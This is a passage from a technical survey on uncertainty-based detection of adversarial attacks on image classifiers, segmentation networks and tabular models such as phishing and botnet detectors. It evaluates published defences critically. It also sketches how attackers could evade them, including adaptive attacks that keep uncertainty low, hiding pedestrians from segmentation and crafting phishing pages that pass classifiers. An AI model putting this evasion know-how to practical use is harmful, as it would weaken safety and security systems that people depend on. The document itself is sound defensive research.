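| Training data and out-of-distribution data | Clean answered, evidential | Clean answered, C-EDL | Out-of-distribution answered, evidential | Out-of-distribution answered, C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 96.6 | 94.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
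| MNIST, KMNIST | 95.4 | 92.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, EMNIST | 92.7 | 89.9 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 67.3 | 54.7 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 63.3 | 53.2 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Oxford Flowers, Deep Weeds | 63.7 | 47.5 | 8.9 | 1.8 |

On MNIST, clean coverage (the share of clean inputs that a system classifies rather than rejects) fell by two or three percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN, it fell by nearly 13 points, so the system rejected almost a fifth of the clean photographs that the evidential network would have classified. On flowers, it rejected about a quarter. Barker and colleagues describe the loss on CIFAR-10 as negligible, which is hard to accept when the system now classifies little more than half of its legitimate inputs. Some of the improvement on attacked and out-of-distribution inputs may come from classifying fewer inputs overall. A fairer comparison would set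 each system's threshold so that all classify the same share of clean inputs.

Neither C-EDL nor relaxed evidential learning is consistently better. Relaxed evidential learning changes the training loss and replaces the 1 in $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ with a smaller constant. On the flower dataset, it answered 1.25% of the attacked images and 64.8% of the clean ones, compared with 1.9% and 47.5% for C-EDL, and it needed only one pass. It did much worse than C-EDL on the other pairs, answering 49.1% of attacked inputs with Fashion-MNIST.

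Another variant scales the network's outputs by an estimate of how close the input's internal features are to the training data. With Fashion-MNIST, it reduced the share of attacked inputs that the network answered to 28.7%, but on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, it raised that share from 14.0% to 31.9%. The 2017 kernel density detector had similarly uneven results.

The thresholds limit what one can conclude from these tables. Barker and colleagues chose each threshold on validation data from both datasets in a pair, to separate the training distribution from the out-of-distribution set as well as possible. A defender who does not know what unfamiliar inputs will look like cannot do this. The thresholds also differ between pairs, so the rows do not share an operating point. The choice of score mattered less. On MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, C-EDL answered 15.5% of attacked inputs with a threshold on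 differential entropy (a measure of the Dirichlet's spread), 14.3% with total evidence and 17.6% with mutual information.

The method needs five passes through the network instead of one, plus the transformations. The smoothed version needs 50 passes, and a processor can run the five views together as a batch. Using more views reduced the share of attacked and out-of-distribution inputs answered, but it also slightly lowered clean coverage and increased running times. Barker and colleagues also tried dropout passes in place of transformed views. With the same discount, this version answered 21.6% of attacked inputs on MNIST with Fashion-MNIST and 9.4% on CIFAR-10 with SVHN, so dropout was a weaker source of disagreement on those datasets. It did better than the transformations only on flowers, where it answered 1.1%.

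### An attack that knows about the views

Barker and colleagues also used FGSM and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. C-EDL gave predictions for almost none of the FGSM inputs and very few of the noisy ones. These results add little, because FGSM is the weaker of the two gradient attacks, and random noise tests tolerance to corruption rather than to changes chosen to deceive the network.

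As the 2025 paper describes them, none of the three attacks takes the transformations into account. PGD follows the gradient of the loss at the untransformed input, so it finds a change that works for the image in its exact position but may not work after a rotation of ten degrees. The attacker is therefore unaware of the defence, and the low percentages in the table measure how easily moving the image breaks an ordinary adversarial example.

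A suitable adaptive attack would draw random rotations, shifts and noise at each step, compute the evidence for each resulting view and follow the gradient of the average. Every operation in C-EDL, including the discount, is differentiable almost everywhere, so the attacker could also include $C$ in the objective. The attacker would aim for high evidence for the same wrong class in every view, which keeps $C$ low and $S$ high. Carlini and Wagner defeated dropout using the same principle. Their attack needed larger changes to the image, and an attack on C-EDL may need them too. Judging by the 2025 paper, no one has yet tested whether such an attack would succeed within the budgets that Barker and colleagues used.

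### Evidential networks that classify attacks

The defences described so far use the uncertainty of the classifier under attack. *AEGIS* (2026), a detection framework for vision sensors, instead puts the evidential network in a separate final stage. Earlier stages extract features that describe how unstable an input is, and the evidential network uses these features to sort the input into one of six adversarial categories ($K = 6$). An input that produces no evidence has uncertainty $u = 1$, and the system can send uncertain cases to a person.

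A high uncertainty score means something different in this arrangement. *AEGIS* relies on the premise that attacked inputs lie outside the training distribution and should therefore produce little evidence. But a network trained to recognise particular kinds of attack should produce plenty of evidence when given one. High uncertainty would more plausibly indicate an unknown kind of attack, or a case between two categories. The defender should then also treat a confident attack label as an alarm, and use $u$ to decide how far to trust the label. An attacker who knows the system could try to lower $u$ while moving the input into the wrong category, which would require following the gradient through both the feature extraction and the evidential network.

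## Detecting attacks on semantic segmentation from per-pixel uncertainty

A semantic segmentation network classifies each pixel of an image. For each pixel, it outputs a probability for every class, such as road, car or pedestrian, and the most probable class becomes the pixel's label. A street photograph of 512 by 1,024 pixels therefore produces 524,288 predictions, each with its own uncertainty, and a detector has to combine these uncertainties to decide whether the photograph was attacked. The predictions depend on each other, because the network uses a pixel's surroundings to classify it.

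Most of the experiments below use Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from German cities in which pixels are labelled with 19 classes. The usual measure of segmentation quality is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average of the IoU over all classes. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels given that class in both the prediction and the correct map, divided by the number given that class in at least one of them. If the predicted and true car areas each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the IoU for cars is 80/120, or 0.67.

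### What an attacker can do to the map

FGSM and PGD apply directly to semantic segmentation. The attacker averages the loss over all pixels and follows its gradient, which scrambles the predicted label map. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong labels, while a targeted attack usually aims for the class with the lowest predicted probability at each pixel. Neither produces a map that looks like a real street.

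An attacker who wants a plausible segmentation map can use the map of another street scene as the target and change the image until the model assigns most pixels the labels of that scene. The attacker can also compute a single noise pattern by averaging gradients over many training images, then add it to any new image without further computation.

A subtler attack deletes a single class. To hide pedestrians, the attacker sets the target label of each pedestrian pixel to the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, and keeps the predicted label everywhere else. If the attack succeeds, a person on the pavement is labelled as pavement and the wall behind. The loss has separate weights for hiding the pedestrians and for preserving the other labels.

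A patch attack changes only a small rectangle of an image, but it can cause errors outside that rectangle because the network uses context to label each pixel. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) made networks mislabel distant parts of an image by altering as little as 2.3% of its area.

*Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) measures an attack's effect by the share of pixels the network mislabels. On clean Cityscapes images, this share was between 4% and 7%. Attacks that made the network predict a different scene raised it to only about 50%, because streets and skies often occupy the same pixels in both scenes. Attacks that removed pedestrians from the prediction changed the fewest labels, raising the share to about 15%, though they may have the worst consequences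 for a self-driving car.

### Agreement between overlapping patches

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, based an early detector on context. It cuts two overlapping 512×512-pixel patches from the image, offset by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, and the network segments each one separately. The detector computes the mIoU between the two patches' labels in the overlap and averages it over up to 50 random pairs. The labels mostly agree on a clean image. They often disagree on an attacked image, because a perturbation designed for the whole image loses much of its effect in a patch.

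The same idea gives an uncertainty score for each pixel. Xiao and colleagues segmented many patches containing the pixel, took one predicted class from each, and computed the entropy of these predictions. Because each patch contributes only one class, the entropy reflects only disagreement between patches, the part of uncertainty that mutual information measures in a dropout network. On clean images, the entropy was high mainly along the edges of objects.

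The test attacks tried to make the segmentation map show Hello Kitty, a plain colour or, on a second driving dataset, a street without cars. The patch check detected them with an AUROC of nearly 1. A simpler check, which blurs the image and compares the maps before and after, did as well against attackers unaware of the defence. Its AUROC fell sharply when the attacker added the blur to the network as an extra layer and attacked the combination. The patch check's AUROC stayed near 1 even when the attacker optimised for the target on both the whole image and a random selection of patches.

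Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible patches. In a full-size Cityscapes image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, a patch can be placed in about 788,000 positions. But neighbouring patches contain almost the same context, so an attacker need not handle each one separately. Carlini and Wagner fooled dropout by attacking only a few of its random sub-networks, and an attack that drew new patches at every step might work here too. The choice of targets may also have made the attacks easier to detect, since nothing in a patch of road supports the labels of a cartoon cat. Deleting a pedestrian might be harder to detect because the surroundings support the label "pavement".

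The check also takes a lot of computation, because its 50 pairs of patches contain as many pixels as 12.5 full-size images. Maag and Fischer cited this computation and the narrow range of attacks in the original tests as reasons for not comparing their own method with the check. They called it the only earlier detector for segmentation, but Nakka and Salzmann had also proposed one, which uses the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average clean features, relative to how much clean features normally vary in that direction.

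Xiao and colleagues also found that attacked images rarely fooled a second segmentation network, even one with the same architecture trained from different starting weights. Between image classifiers with the same architecture, adversarial examples did transfer. Segmentation networks may therefore be harder than classifiers to attack without access to the target network.

### From an uncertainty map to a decision

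Maag and Fischer's method needs only one pass through the network and uses nothing but its output. With Resner, they extended it to more attacks and networks in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024). For pixel $z$, let $p_{z,k}$ be the probability of class $k$ out of $K$ classes, with $p_{z,(1)}$ the largest probability and $p_{z,(2)}$ the second largest. The method computes three measures, here in their 2024 form:

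$$E_z = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{z,k}\log p_{z,k}, \qquad V_z = 1 - p_{z,(1)}, \qquad M_z = p_{z,(1)} - p_{z,(2)}$$

$E_z$ is the entropy divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. $V_z$, which Maag and Fischer call the variation ratio, is the total probability of all classes except the predicted one and, unlike the measure of the same name for Bayesian networks, needs no repeated passes. $M_z$ is the probability margin, which falls as uncertainty rises. The 2023 version used one minus this margin and did not normalise the entropy, but neither difference affects how a single measure ranks images by uncertainty.

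The table shows the measures for four kinds of pixel with 19 classes.

| Class probabilities | Entropy | Variation ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.235 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50, with the rest spread evenly over 18 classes | 0.726 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Even over all 19 classes | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

The variation ratio is the same for the second and third pixels. The second is more uncertain by margin because two classes tie, while the third is more uncertain by entropy because its probability is spread over more classes. All three measures come from a single set of probabilities, so they mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

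The method averages each measure and each class's probability over all pixels, which gives a feature vector of 22 numbers for each Cityscapes image. The simplest detector uses just a threshold on the mean entropy. Two outlier detectors learn only from clean images. One is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the clean feature vectors, and the other fits an ellipsoid to them. A logistic regression learns from both clean and attacked images. The 2024 paper added a small network with two convolutional layers that takes the complete entropy map instead of the averages.

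Averaging the entropy over all pixels can hide a local attack. Suppose every pixel starts with class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, which give an entropy of 0.033. If an attack changes the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.50 in 10% of the pixels, the mean entropy rises to about 0.054. If it changes only 1% of them, the mean rises to 0.035. A detector can use such a small difference only if the mean varies little between clean images, but it probably varies a good deal, since a crowded junction has more edges than an empty road. A network that takes the whole uncertainty map as input could instead learn to recognise a cluster of uncertain pixels.

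A classifier may also be able to use the mean class probabilities to detect an attack that imposes the same scene on every image, because the attacked images have similar class proportions. These probabilities are less useful against pedestrian deletion, because a street with no pedestrians also has a low mean probability for the pedestrian class.

### Results on street scenes

Maag and colleagues tested five segmentation networks on Cityscapes. PIDNet, DDRNet and DeepLabv3+ are convolutional, while SETR and SegFormer are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. The five networks' mIoU on clean images ranged from 77% to 82%. The researchers trained the logistic regression and the small network on clean images and one weak attack, a targeted FGSM with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They tested the detectors on other attacks, so the detectors had to generalise.

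Detection was easier when FGSM used a larger budget and when it was targeted rather than untargeted. On DeepLabv3+, the AUROC for detecting attacks that delete a class was between 0.80 and 1.00, although such attacks leave most labels unchanged. In the 2023 experiments, the logistic regression detected pedestrian deletion on DeepLabv3+ with 96.89% accuracy at the best threshold.

The settings of the deletion attack may partly explain that last result. Maag and Fischer used a single noise pattern for all images, with a budget of 25.5, whereas their FGSM budgets stopped at 16. The attack also stopped pushing a pixel towards its target label once that label's probability exceeded 0.75. A pixel at 0.75/0.25 has a normalised entropy of 0.19, almost six times that of a pixel at 0.98/0.02. An attacker could raise this limit without knowing about the detector, and doing so would probably leave less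 uncertainty. The 2024 tests also included attacks computed separately for each image that relabelled cars or pedestrians as street, so the good results do not depend entirely on the fixed pattern.

The detectors' clearest failure was against untargeted iterative FGSM, a strong attack that they detected poorly on DeepLabv3+. Under this attack, the network predicted only a few classes, in large connected areas, and often with low uncertainty. In the 2023 paper's entropy maps, only the boundaries between these areas were bright, and the mean uncertainty was lower than on clean images. A detector that rejects images with high entropy would treat such an image as especially safe. Smith and Gal saw the same pattern in image classifiers under iterative attacks.

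An outlier detector trained only on clean images can respond to unusually low uncertainty as well as high. A logistic regression trained on a weak targeted attack may learn that attacks raise uncertainty and misclassify those that lower it. On DDRNet, the outlier detectors did better than the supervised ones, which suggests that the training attack did not represent the others well. On the transformers, the supervised detectors were clearly better, so neither approach can be recommended for every network.

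Attacks that impose another scene were also harder to detect when the model was confident in the false map. Targeted PGD and the fixed noise pattern produced large areas of confident labels. The detectors did better against two other attacks, which reproduced the target map well but left areas of high uncertainty.

Detection scores were generally lower on the transformers. Maag and colleagues connect this with robustness, because attacks changed fewer labels on those networks and so left less to detect. A low score is less worrying if the attack failed, but accuracy and AUROC penalise a missed attack equally whether or not it succeeded. Patch attacks in the 2023 paper were also easier to detect on the network they damaged more. The difference in mislabelled pixels between the two networks was 36 percentage points.

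### What the headline accuracy means

Maag and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 89.36% over all attacks and networks. For each result, they tried 40 thresholds and kept the one with the highest accuracy. A defender would have to choose the threshold before seeing the attack, and the best threshold for a strong FGSM attack may be useless against one that lowers the mean entropy. The 89.36% is therefore an upper estimate of the detectors' accuracy in use.

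Even taken at face value, this accuracy would lead to many false alarms. If the test set is half clean and half attacked, and the errors split evenly, the detector flags 10.6% of clean images, so nearly all its alarms would be false when attacks are rare. Maag and colleagues also measured the detection rate with false alarms fixed at 5%, which is closer to what a defender needs. But even 5% would be too many for a camera that records several frames per second.

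### Later tests and other measures

An independent comparison is less favourable to mean entropy. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) used a small SegFormer network on Cityscapes, with perturbation strengths from 1 to 16. It also proposed a new uncertainty measure that requires training the network with a different kind of output.

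A Hadamard code gives each class a string of bits that differs from every other class's string in exactly half its positions. With 19 classes, the string needs at least 32 bits. The network predicts each bit separately, and a decoder estimates the class probabilities that best fit the predicted bits. Any remaining mismatch suggests a problem with the input.

With four classes, for example, the strings are 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. If the network predicts 1100, the decoder gives the third class a probability of 1 and the mismatch is zero. If the network predicts 1000, which matches no class, the decoder splits the probability evenly between the last three classes, and the mismatch, summed over the classes, is 1. A softmax could produce the same three-way split, but it would not show that the prediction was inconsistent.

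In clean images, the mismatch tends to be larger at pixels with more uncertain labels. One version of the detector therefore uses clean images to estimate, for each level of uncertainty, a limit that 85% of pixels stay below. An image's score is the share of its pixels above their limit. A busy street should then cause fewer false alarms than it would if the score were a simple average of the mismatch.

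The table gives AUROC over all perturbation strengths. Feature squeezing compares the network's predictions for the original image with those for smoothed or simplified copies, and needs three passes.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Deleting cars | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.450 | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.716 |
| Hadamard mismatch | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.759 | 0.685 | 0.644 | 0.802 |
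| Feature squeezing | 0.971 | 0.982 | 0.780 | 0.642 | 0.654 | 0.807 |

Mean entropy did worse than chance when the attack deleted cars. Attacked images tended to have slightly lower entropy than clean ones, probably because deleting an object also deletes its uncertain edges. This contrasts with the AUROC of at least 0.80 for class deletion on DeepLabv3+, but the network, attack settings and some of the detectors differed. Görnhardt and colleagues also tested a version of the 2024 detector that takes the whole entropy map as input. It was the best single-pass detector against FGSM, on which it had been trained, but it generalised poorly and its overall score was 0.748.

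The results for PGD are harder to reconcile with the earlier failure on iterative FGSM, which is a very similar attack. Mean entropy detected PGD well here, but less well at the largest attack strength than at moderate ones. This fits the idea that a strong enough attack produces a wrong map with low uncertainty. The strength at which this happens probably depends on the network and the number of steps.

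The overall score is roughly the average of the other five columns, so it hides the failure on car deletion. It also counts random noise as something to detect, not as a harmless change. Even the Hadamard detector caught only 31.9% of the car-deletion images when it flagged 5% of clean ones. Its AUROC for this attack rose from 0.61 at the lowest attack strength to 0.92 at the highest.

On ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, every detector performed much closer to chance, and mean entropy detected FGSM and PGD attacks better than the Hadamard detector did. Görnhardt and colleagues suggest that with so many classes, networks are uncertain even about clean images. Good results on street scenes may therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector works in other applications.

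Other recent work adds less. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) shows how much FGSM degrades segmentation but gives no detection rate for each attack. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) applies Monte Carlo dropout to data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Uncertainty rose markedly when the data contained spoofed points, even though the model was trained only on genuine data. But the spoofed points were spread uniformly, and an attacker could choose positions that keep the uncertainty low.

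### If the attacker knows about the detector

Both papers by Maag and her co-authors allow the attacker full access to the segmentation network but assume that the detector stays private. Neither tests an adaptive attack. The detector's secrecy would be hard to rely on, because Maag and Fischer published their code and Cityscapes is widely available. A partly informed attacker could train a similar detector and attack that. In the simplest version of the detector, only the threshold on the mean entropy is secret.

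Averages are also easy to manipulate, because the attacker can offset a suspicious area by lowering the uncertainty elsewhere. In the earlier example, moving 1% of the pixels to 0.50/0.50 raised the mean entropy from 0.033 to 0.035. The attacker can cancel that rise by increasing the top probability of the remaining pixels only from 0.98 to about 0.9815. No label has to change, and pixels far from any pedestrian can contribute. A detector that takes the whole map as input could still detect the uncertain cluster, so the attacker would also have to make the false labels confident.

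Matching all 22 averages would be harder than matching one, but each is a differentiable function of the network's output, so the attacker can add a loss term that keeps them close to their values on the clean image. The Hadamard decoder is also differentiable, and a confident string for the wrong class produces no mismatch. The attacks in Görnhardt and colleagues' comparison do not target the mismatch, and feature squeezing closely resembles the blur check that failed once the attacker took it into account. Xiao and colleagues' patch check is the only detector in this section with good results against an adaptive attack, and those results cover only attacks that make the network output an unrelated segmentation map.

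## Detecting altered records in tabular data

An attacker can slightly change any of the half a million pixels in a street photograph, but a record in a table may have only 50 features, many of which cannot be changed slightly. For example, a phishing detector may describe a web page by the number of links on it, the length of its address and whether it uses HTTPS. Banks use similar records to assess loans, and network administrators use them to find infected devices.

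### What counts as a small change to a record

All pixels share one scale, so a single budget can cover them. A record mixes counts, yes-or-no answers and unordered categories, and a budget of 0.1 means nothing for a feature such as a person's occupation. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, use four kinds of constraint to describe what an attacker can do:

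- Mutability constraints list the features that the attacker can change.
- Boundary constraints give each feature a minimum and a maximum.
- Type constraints say whether a feature is continuous, discrete or categorical.
- Relation constraints link features to each other. In credit data, for example, a customer's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts.

An attack can turn a relation into a penalty that falls to zero when the record is valid. For the credit example, the penalty is

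$$\max(0,\ \text{open accounts} - \text{total accounts})$$

If an attack raises the number of open accounts to 12 when the total number of accounts is 10, the penalty is 2. The constraints also help the defender, because a system can quarantine an impossible record without calculating any uncertainty.

In image attacks, the perturbation budget is meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice. Tabular data has no equivalent standard, since even an expert may not know whether a record looks odd. *Non-Uniform Adversarial Perturbations for Discrete Tabular Datasets* measures distance between learned numerical representations of the features. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* instead considers attackers with a limited financial budget. This suits fraud and phishing, where a criminal can add hidden links to a page for free but must pay for a new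 domain name.

Many tabular classifiers are decision trees or combinations of them. A tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves its prediction the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to change the input. Trees are still vulnerable, because a change that crosses the right threshold can reverse the prediction.

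### The Feature Importance Guided Attack

*Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets* (Gressel, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) presents FIGA, an attack that needs no gradient. FIGA makes a record resemble the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The attacker needs to know which features the classifier uses and their average values in each class, but not what kind of model it is.

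FIGA first ranks the features by how much they help to separate the classes. It then compares the class averages to choose a direction for each feature. If legitimate pages have more links than phishing pages, FIGA adds links. After scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, it changes the $n$ most important ones:

$$x_i' = \mathrm{clip}\left(x_i + d_i\,\frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_j x_j,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

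Here $d_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the sum runs over all the record's features. Clipping keeps each value within the range found in the training data. Finally, FIGA converts the values back to their original units and rounds discrete features towards their original values.

The attacker can tune the ranking method, $n$ and $\epsilon$. Unlike an image budget, $\epsilon$ sets the total change relative to the record's own values. Suppose a record's scaled features add up to 6. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $n = 10$, each chosen feature moves by 0.3, or 30% of its range. With $\epsilon = 4$ and $n = 20$, the step is 1.2, so each of the 20 features moves to one end of its range, and the altered record may have little in common with the original.

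Gressel and colleagues tested FIGA on four phishing datasets and a dataset of personal incomes, which they count as financial. They report an average success rate (the share of previously detected cases that the classifier then missed) of 94%. Their main dataset had 348,739 web pages with 52 features each. The table gives the best result for each classifier on this dataset and the success rate when the researchers had to build real phishing pages.

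| Classifier | $\epsilon$ for edited features | Success, edited features | Success, real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.246 | 100% | 1.36% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.57 | 100% | 12.69% |
| FastAI tabular network | 0.491 | 100% | 21.09% |
| Decision tree | 4.0 | 98.7% | 24.0% |
| XGBoost (combined trees) | 4.0 | 99.5% | 8.49% |
| Random forest | 4.0 | 96.2% | 10.72% |

The three tree-based models needed the largest $\epsilon$ in the search, so they were harder to fool, although not safe. Gressel and colleagues searched that far because the legitimate pages in their data were on average 2.7 times the size of the phishing pages. They also chose the settings separately for each classifier by trying them all. An attacker who knew only the class averages would need some way to check the classifier's answers to do the same, so the table overstates the success rates for such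 an attacker.

Editing a phishing page's features in a dataset is much easier than building a page that has them. To keep each page working and looking the same, Gressel and colleagues only added invisible HTML elements, which left them eight features to change. These additions also had side effects. For example, extra images increased the amount of text in the page's code. They therefore built the pages, extracted all the features again and gave the new records to the classifiers. The attacks had an average success rate of 13.05%.

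Logistic regression went from the easiest model to fool to the hardest, probably because it relied on features other than the eight. But a 13.05% success rate is still useful to a criminal who produces pages in bulk, since about 1,300 of every 10,000 pages that the classifiers would have caught would get through. An attacker who also changed the page's address or removed elements might do better.

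### Minimum Prediction Deviation

Santhosh, Gressel and Darling (2022), in *Using Uncertainty as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Datasets*, tried to detect FIGA with an uncertainty score called Minimum Prediction Deviation (MPD). Darling (2019) had developed MPD for two-class models in his dissertation, *Using Uncertainty To Interpret Supervised Machine Learning Predictions*. Darling and Stracuzzi's earlier work on malicious websites, *Toward Uncertainty Quantification for Supervised Classification*, also used the spread of an ensemble's predictions to measure uncertainty.

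Field and Darling (2022), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach To Optimizing Machine Learning Decisions with Prediction Uncertainty*, define MPD for any number of classes:

$$\mathrm{MPD}(x) = \min_k \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(1 - Q_k(x))^2\right]}$$

The defender estimates uncertainty by training one model on each of several random resamples of the training data. $Q_k(x)$ is the probability that a model gives to class $k$ for record $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the models. This method works with decision trees as well as neural networks because it needs neither gradients nor dropout.

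Suppose three models assign the label "legitimate" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Their distances from certainty are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which have a root mean square of 0.37. The same calculation for "phishing" gives 0.73. The MPD is the smaller of the two values, 0.37.

With two classes, the score combines the doubt in the average prediction with the disagreement between models. If $\bar q$ is the average probability of the favoured class and $\sigma^2$ is its variance across models, then

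$$\mathrm{MPD}^2 = (1 - \bar q)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The table compares MPD with the entropy-based measures, in nats, for two classes.

| Predictions of the retrained models | MPD | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certain of the same class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All give even odds | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Every probability from 0 to 1 equally common | 0.58 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| Half certain of each class | 0.71 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

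Unlike predictive entropy, MPD separates the last three cases. But a clean, ambiguous record scores 0.50 out of a possible 0.71, so a detector that uses MPD is still likely to reject many such records. Like the other two measures, MPD also misses attacks that make every model predict the same wrong class with high confidence.

Santhosh and colleagues report that, on average, MPD detected 98% of the records FIGA altered, with a false positive rate of 7.8%. FIGA probably makes the models disagree because it changes only some features. Models trained on different resamples can weigh the conflicting evidence from changed and unchanged features differently.

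FIGA does not account for a detector, so these figures most likely apply to an attacker who is unaware of one. An attacker who knew about the detector could still use FIGA. Choosing FIGA's settings already requires a search, so the attacker could train a set of models on similar data and, among the settings that fool the classifier, choose the one with the lowest MPD.

Detection probably also depends on the size of the attack. In *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions*, Doak and Darling (2022) trained a logistic regression on two clusters of points and scored points from a third, unseen cluster. MPD was high near the decision boundary but low in sparsely populated regions far from it, even where the model had no good basis for certainty. They did not test attacks, but a large $\epsilon$ could push a record well past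 the boundary into such a region. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern when BIM continued past the boundary.

Doak and Darling suggest adding the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares the density of training records around a point with the density around its neighbours. A score well above 1 suggests an outlier. LOF might catch FIGA records with unusual combinations of features, since FIGA changes each feature without considering the others. Field and Darling likewise propose that a system decline to act when either MPD or LOF is too high. But each extra test adds its own errors, and in their small demonstration, LOF missed three of 20 outliers and flagged five of 200 ordinary points.

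### What a 7.8% false positive rate means

Suppose one record in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 records, the detector would catch 98 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,792 of the 99,900 unaltered records, so only about 1.2% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. Field and Darling give an example with invented costs for a system that screens web addresses:

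| | Legitimate address | Malicious address |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 20 |
| Block | 5 | 1 |

With these costs, the system should allow an address only if the probability that it is legitimate is at least 19/24, or about 79%.

The same costs can be used to judge the detector, assuming the unaltered records are all legitimate, the classifier would allow every record, and the system blocks whatever the detector flags. Each attack caught saves 19, so the 98 detections save 1,862. The false alarms cost 5 each, or about 38,960 in total. The detector would do more harm than good unless attacks made up more than about 2% of the traffic. A less costly response than blocking, such as a warning or a second automatic check, would lower that threshold.

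### Removing uncertain records from training data

Uncertainty can also help a defender decide which records to train on. *UNBUS* (Taheri, 2022) examines classifiers that detect botnets, which are networks of infected devices under an attacker's control. The attack takes place during training, unlike FIGA, which changes records after training.

Taheri's attack selects the training records with the highest loss and gives them extra influence on the network's weights. The defence scores each training record using entropy, mutual information, variance and the divergence between successive predictions. It then removes the most uncertain records and retrains the network on the rest. The table gives accuracy when the attack uses 10% of the training data. An LSTM is a neural network for sequences, and a CNN-LSTM adds a convolutional layer.

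| Dataset | Network | No attack | Attack | Attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT | LSTM | 98.56% | 28.46% | 62.54% |
| N-BaIoT | CNN-LSTM | 99.02% | 30.76% | 71.94% |
| IoT-23 | LSTM | 98.32% | 31.03% | 73.56% |
| IoT-23 | CNN-LSTM | 99.21% | 32.29% | 76.40% |

The recovery is less impressive than it looks because this is a two-class problem, and simply reversing every answer of the attacked model would give an accuracy of 68% to 72%. On N-BaIoT with the LSTM, that would beat the defence by nine percentage points. The defender also has to know roughly what share of the data the attacker used, because the defence removes the same share. Without a comparison to a network retrained on all the records, it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the uncertainty scores.

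The published figures are also inconsistent. Taheri describes the data as half botnet and half benign. With that split, the attacked LSTM's reported precision of 48.93% and recall of 39.22% on N-BaIoT imply an accuracy of about 49%, but the reported accuracy is 28.46%. The study is therefore weak evidence for using uncertainty to filter training data, and it does not address whether uncertainty can expose an altered record at prediction time.

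### Testing with constrained attacks

More recent tests of tabular models use stronger attacks than FIGA. Simonetto and colleagues' Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines two gradient-based attacks with a search method called MOEVA. CAA tries to increase the model's error while reducing the penalties for broken constraints. MOEVA needs only the model's outputs, so it can handle constraints that have no useful gradient. They applied CAA to neural networks for credit scoring, phishing detection and botnet detection.

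They also vary what the attacker knows, using five levels of access that range from full knowledge of the model and its training data to only a separate dataset from the same distribution. At each level, they test attackers who know the constraints and attackers who do not, which gives ten scenarios. In these terms, FIGA's attacker has information about the training data but no access to the model.

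*TabularBench* uses CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks on five tasks in finance, healthcare and security. It includes seven defences inspired by work on images, all intended to make the classifier more robust. An uncertainty detector needs a different test, because it can succeed by rejecting an altered record even when the classifier mislabels it.

For MPD, that test would have to add the uncertainty score to CAA's objective. If the retrained models are neural networks, the gradient-based attacks could lower the score directly. If they are trees, MOEVA could search for a valid record that all the models confidently misclassify. Such attacks would probably work, because Kopetzki and colleagues had already found Dirichlet-based uncertainty unreliable under attack on tabular data, and Grosse and colleagues had defeated a Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates.

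An attack should count as successful only if the altered record satisfies the constraints, fools the classifier and stays below the detector's threshold. The constraints alone can greatly reduce an attack's success rate, as FIGA's fall from 94% to 13.05% suggests. Evaluations of a detector should therefore also include altered records that an attacker could actually produce.

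## Out-of-distribution detection when the outlier is adversarial

Doak and Darling's suggestion to combine MPD with the Local Outlier Factor treats an altered record as a kind of outlier. If that is right, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might also catch attacks. But an attacker can also target the detector, which may then fail even if it catches attacks aimed only at the classifier.

### The Mahalanobis score

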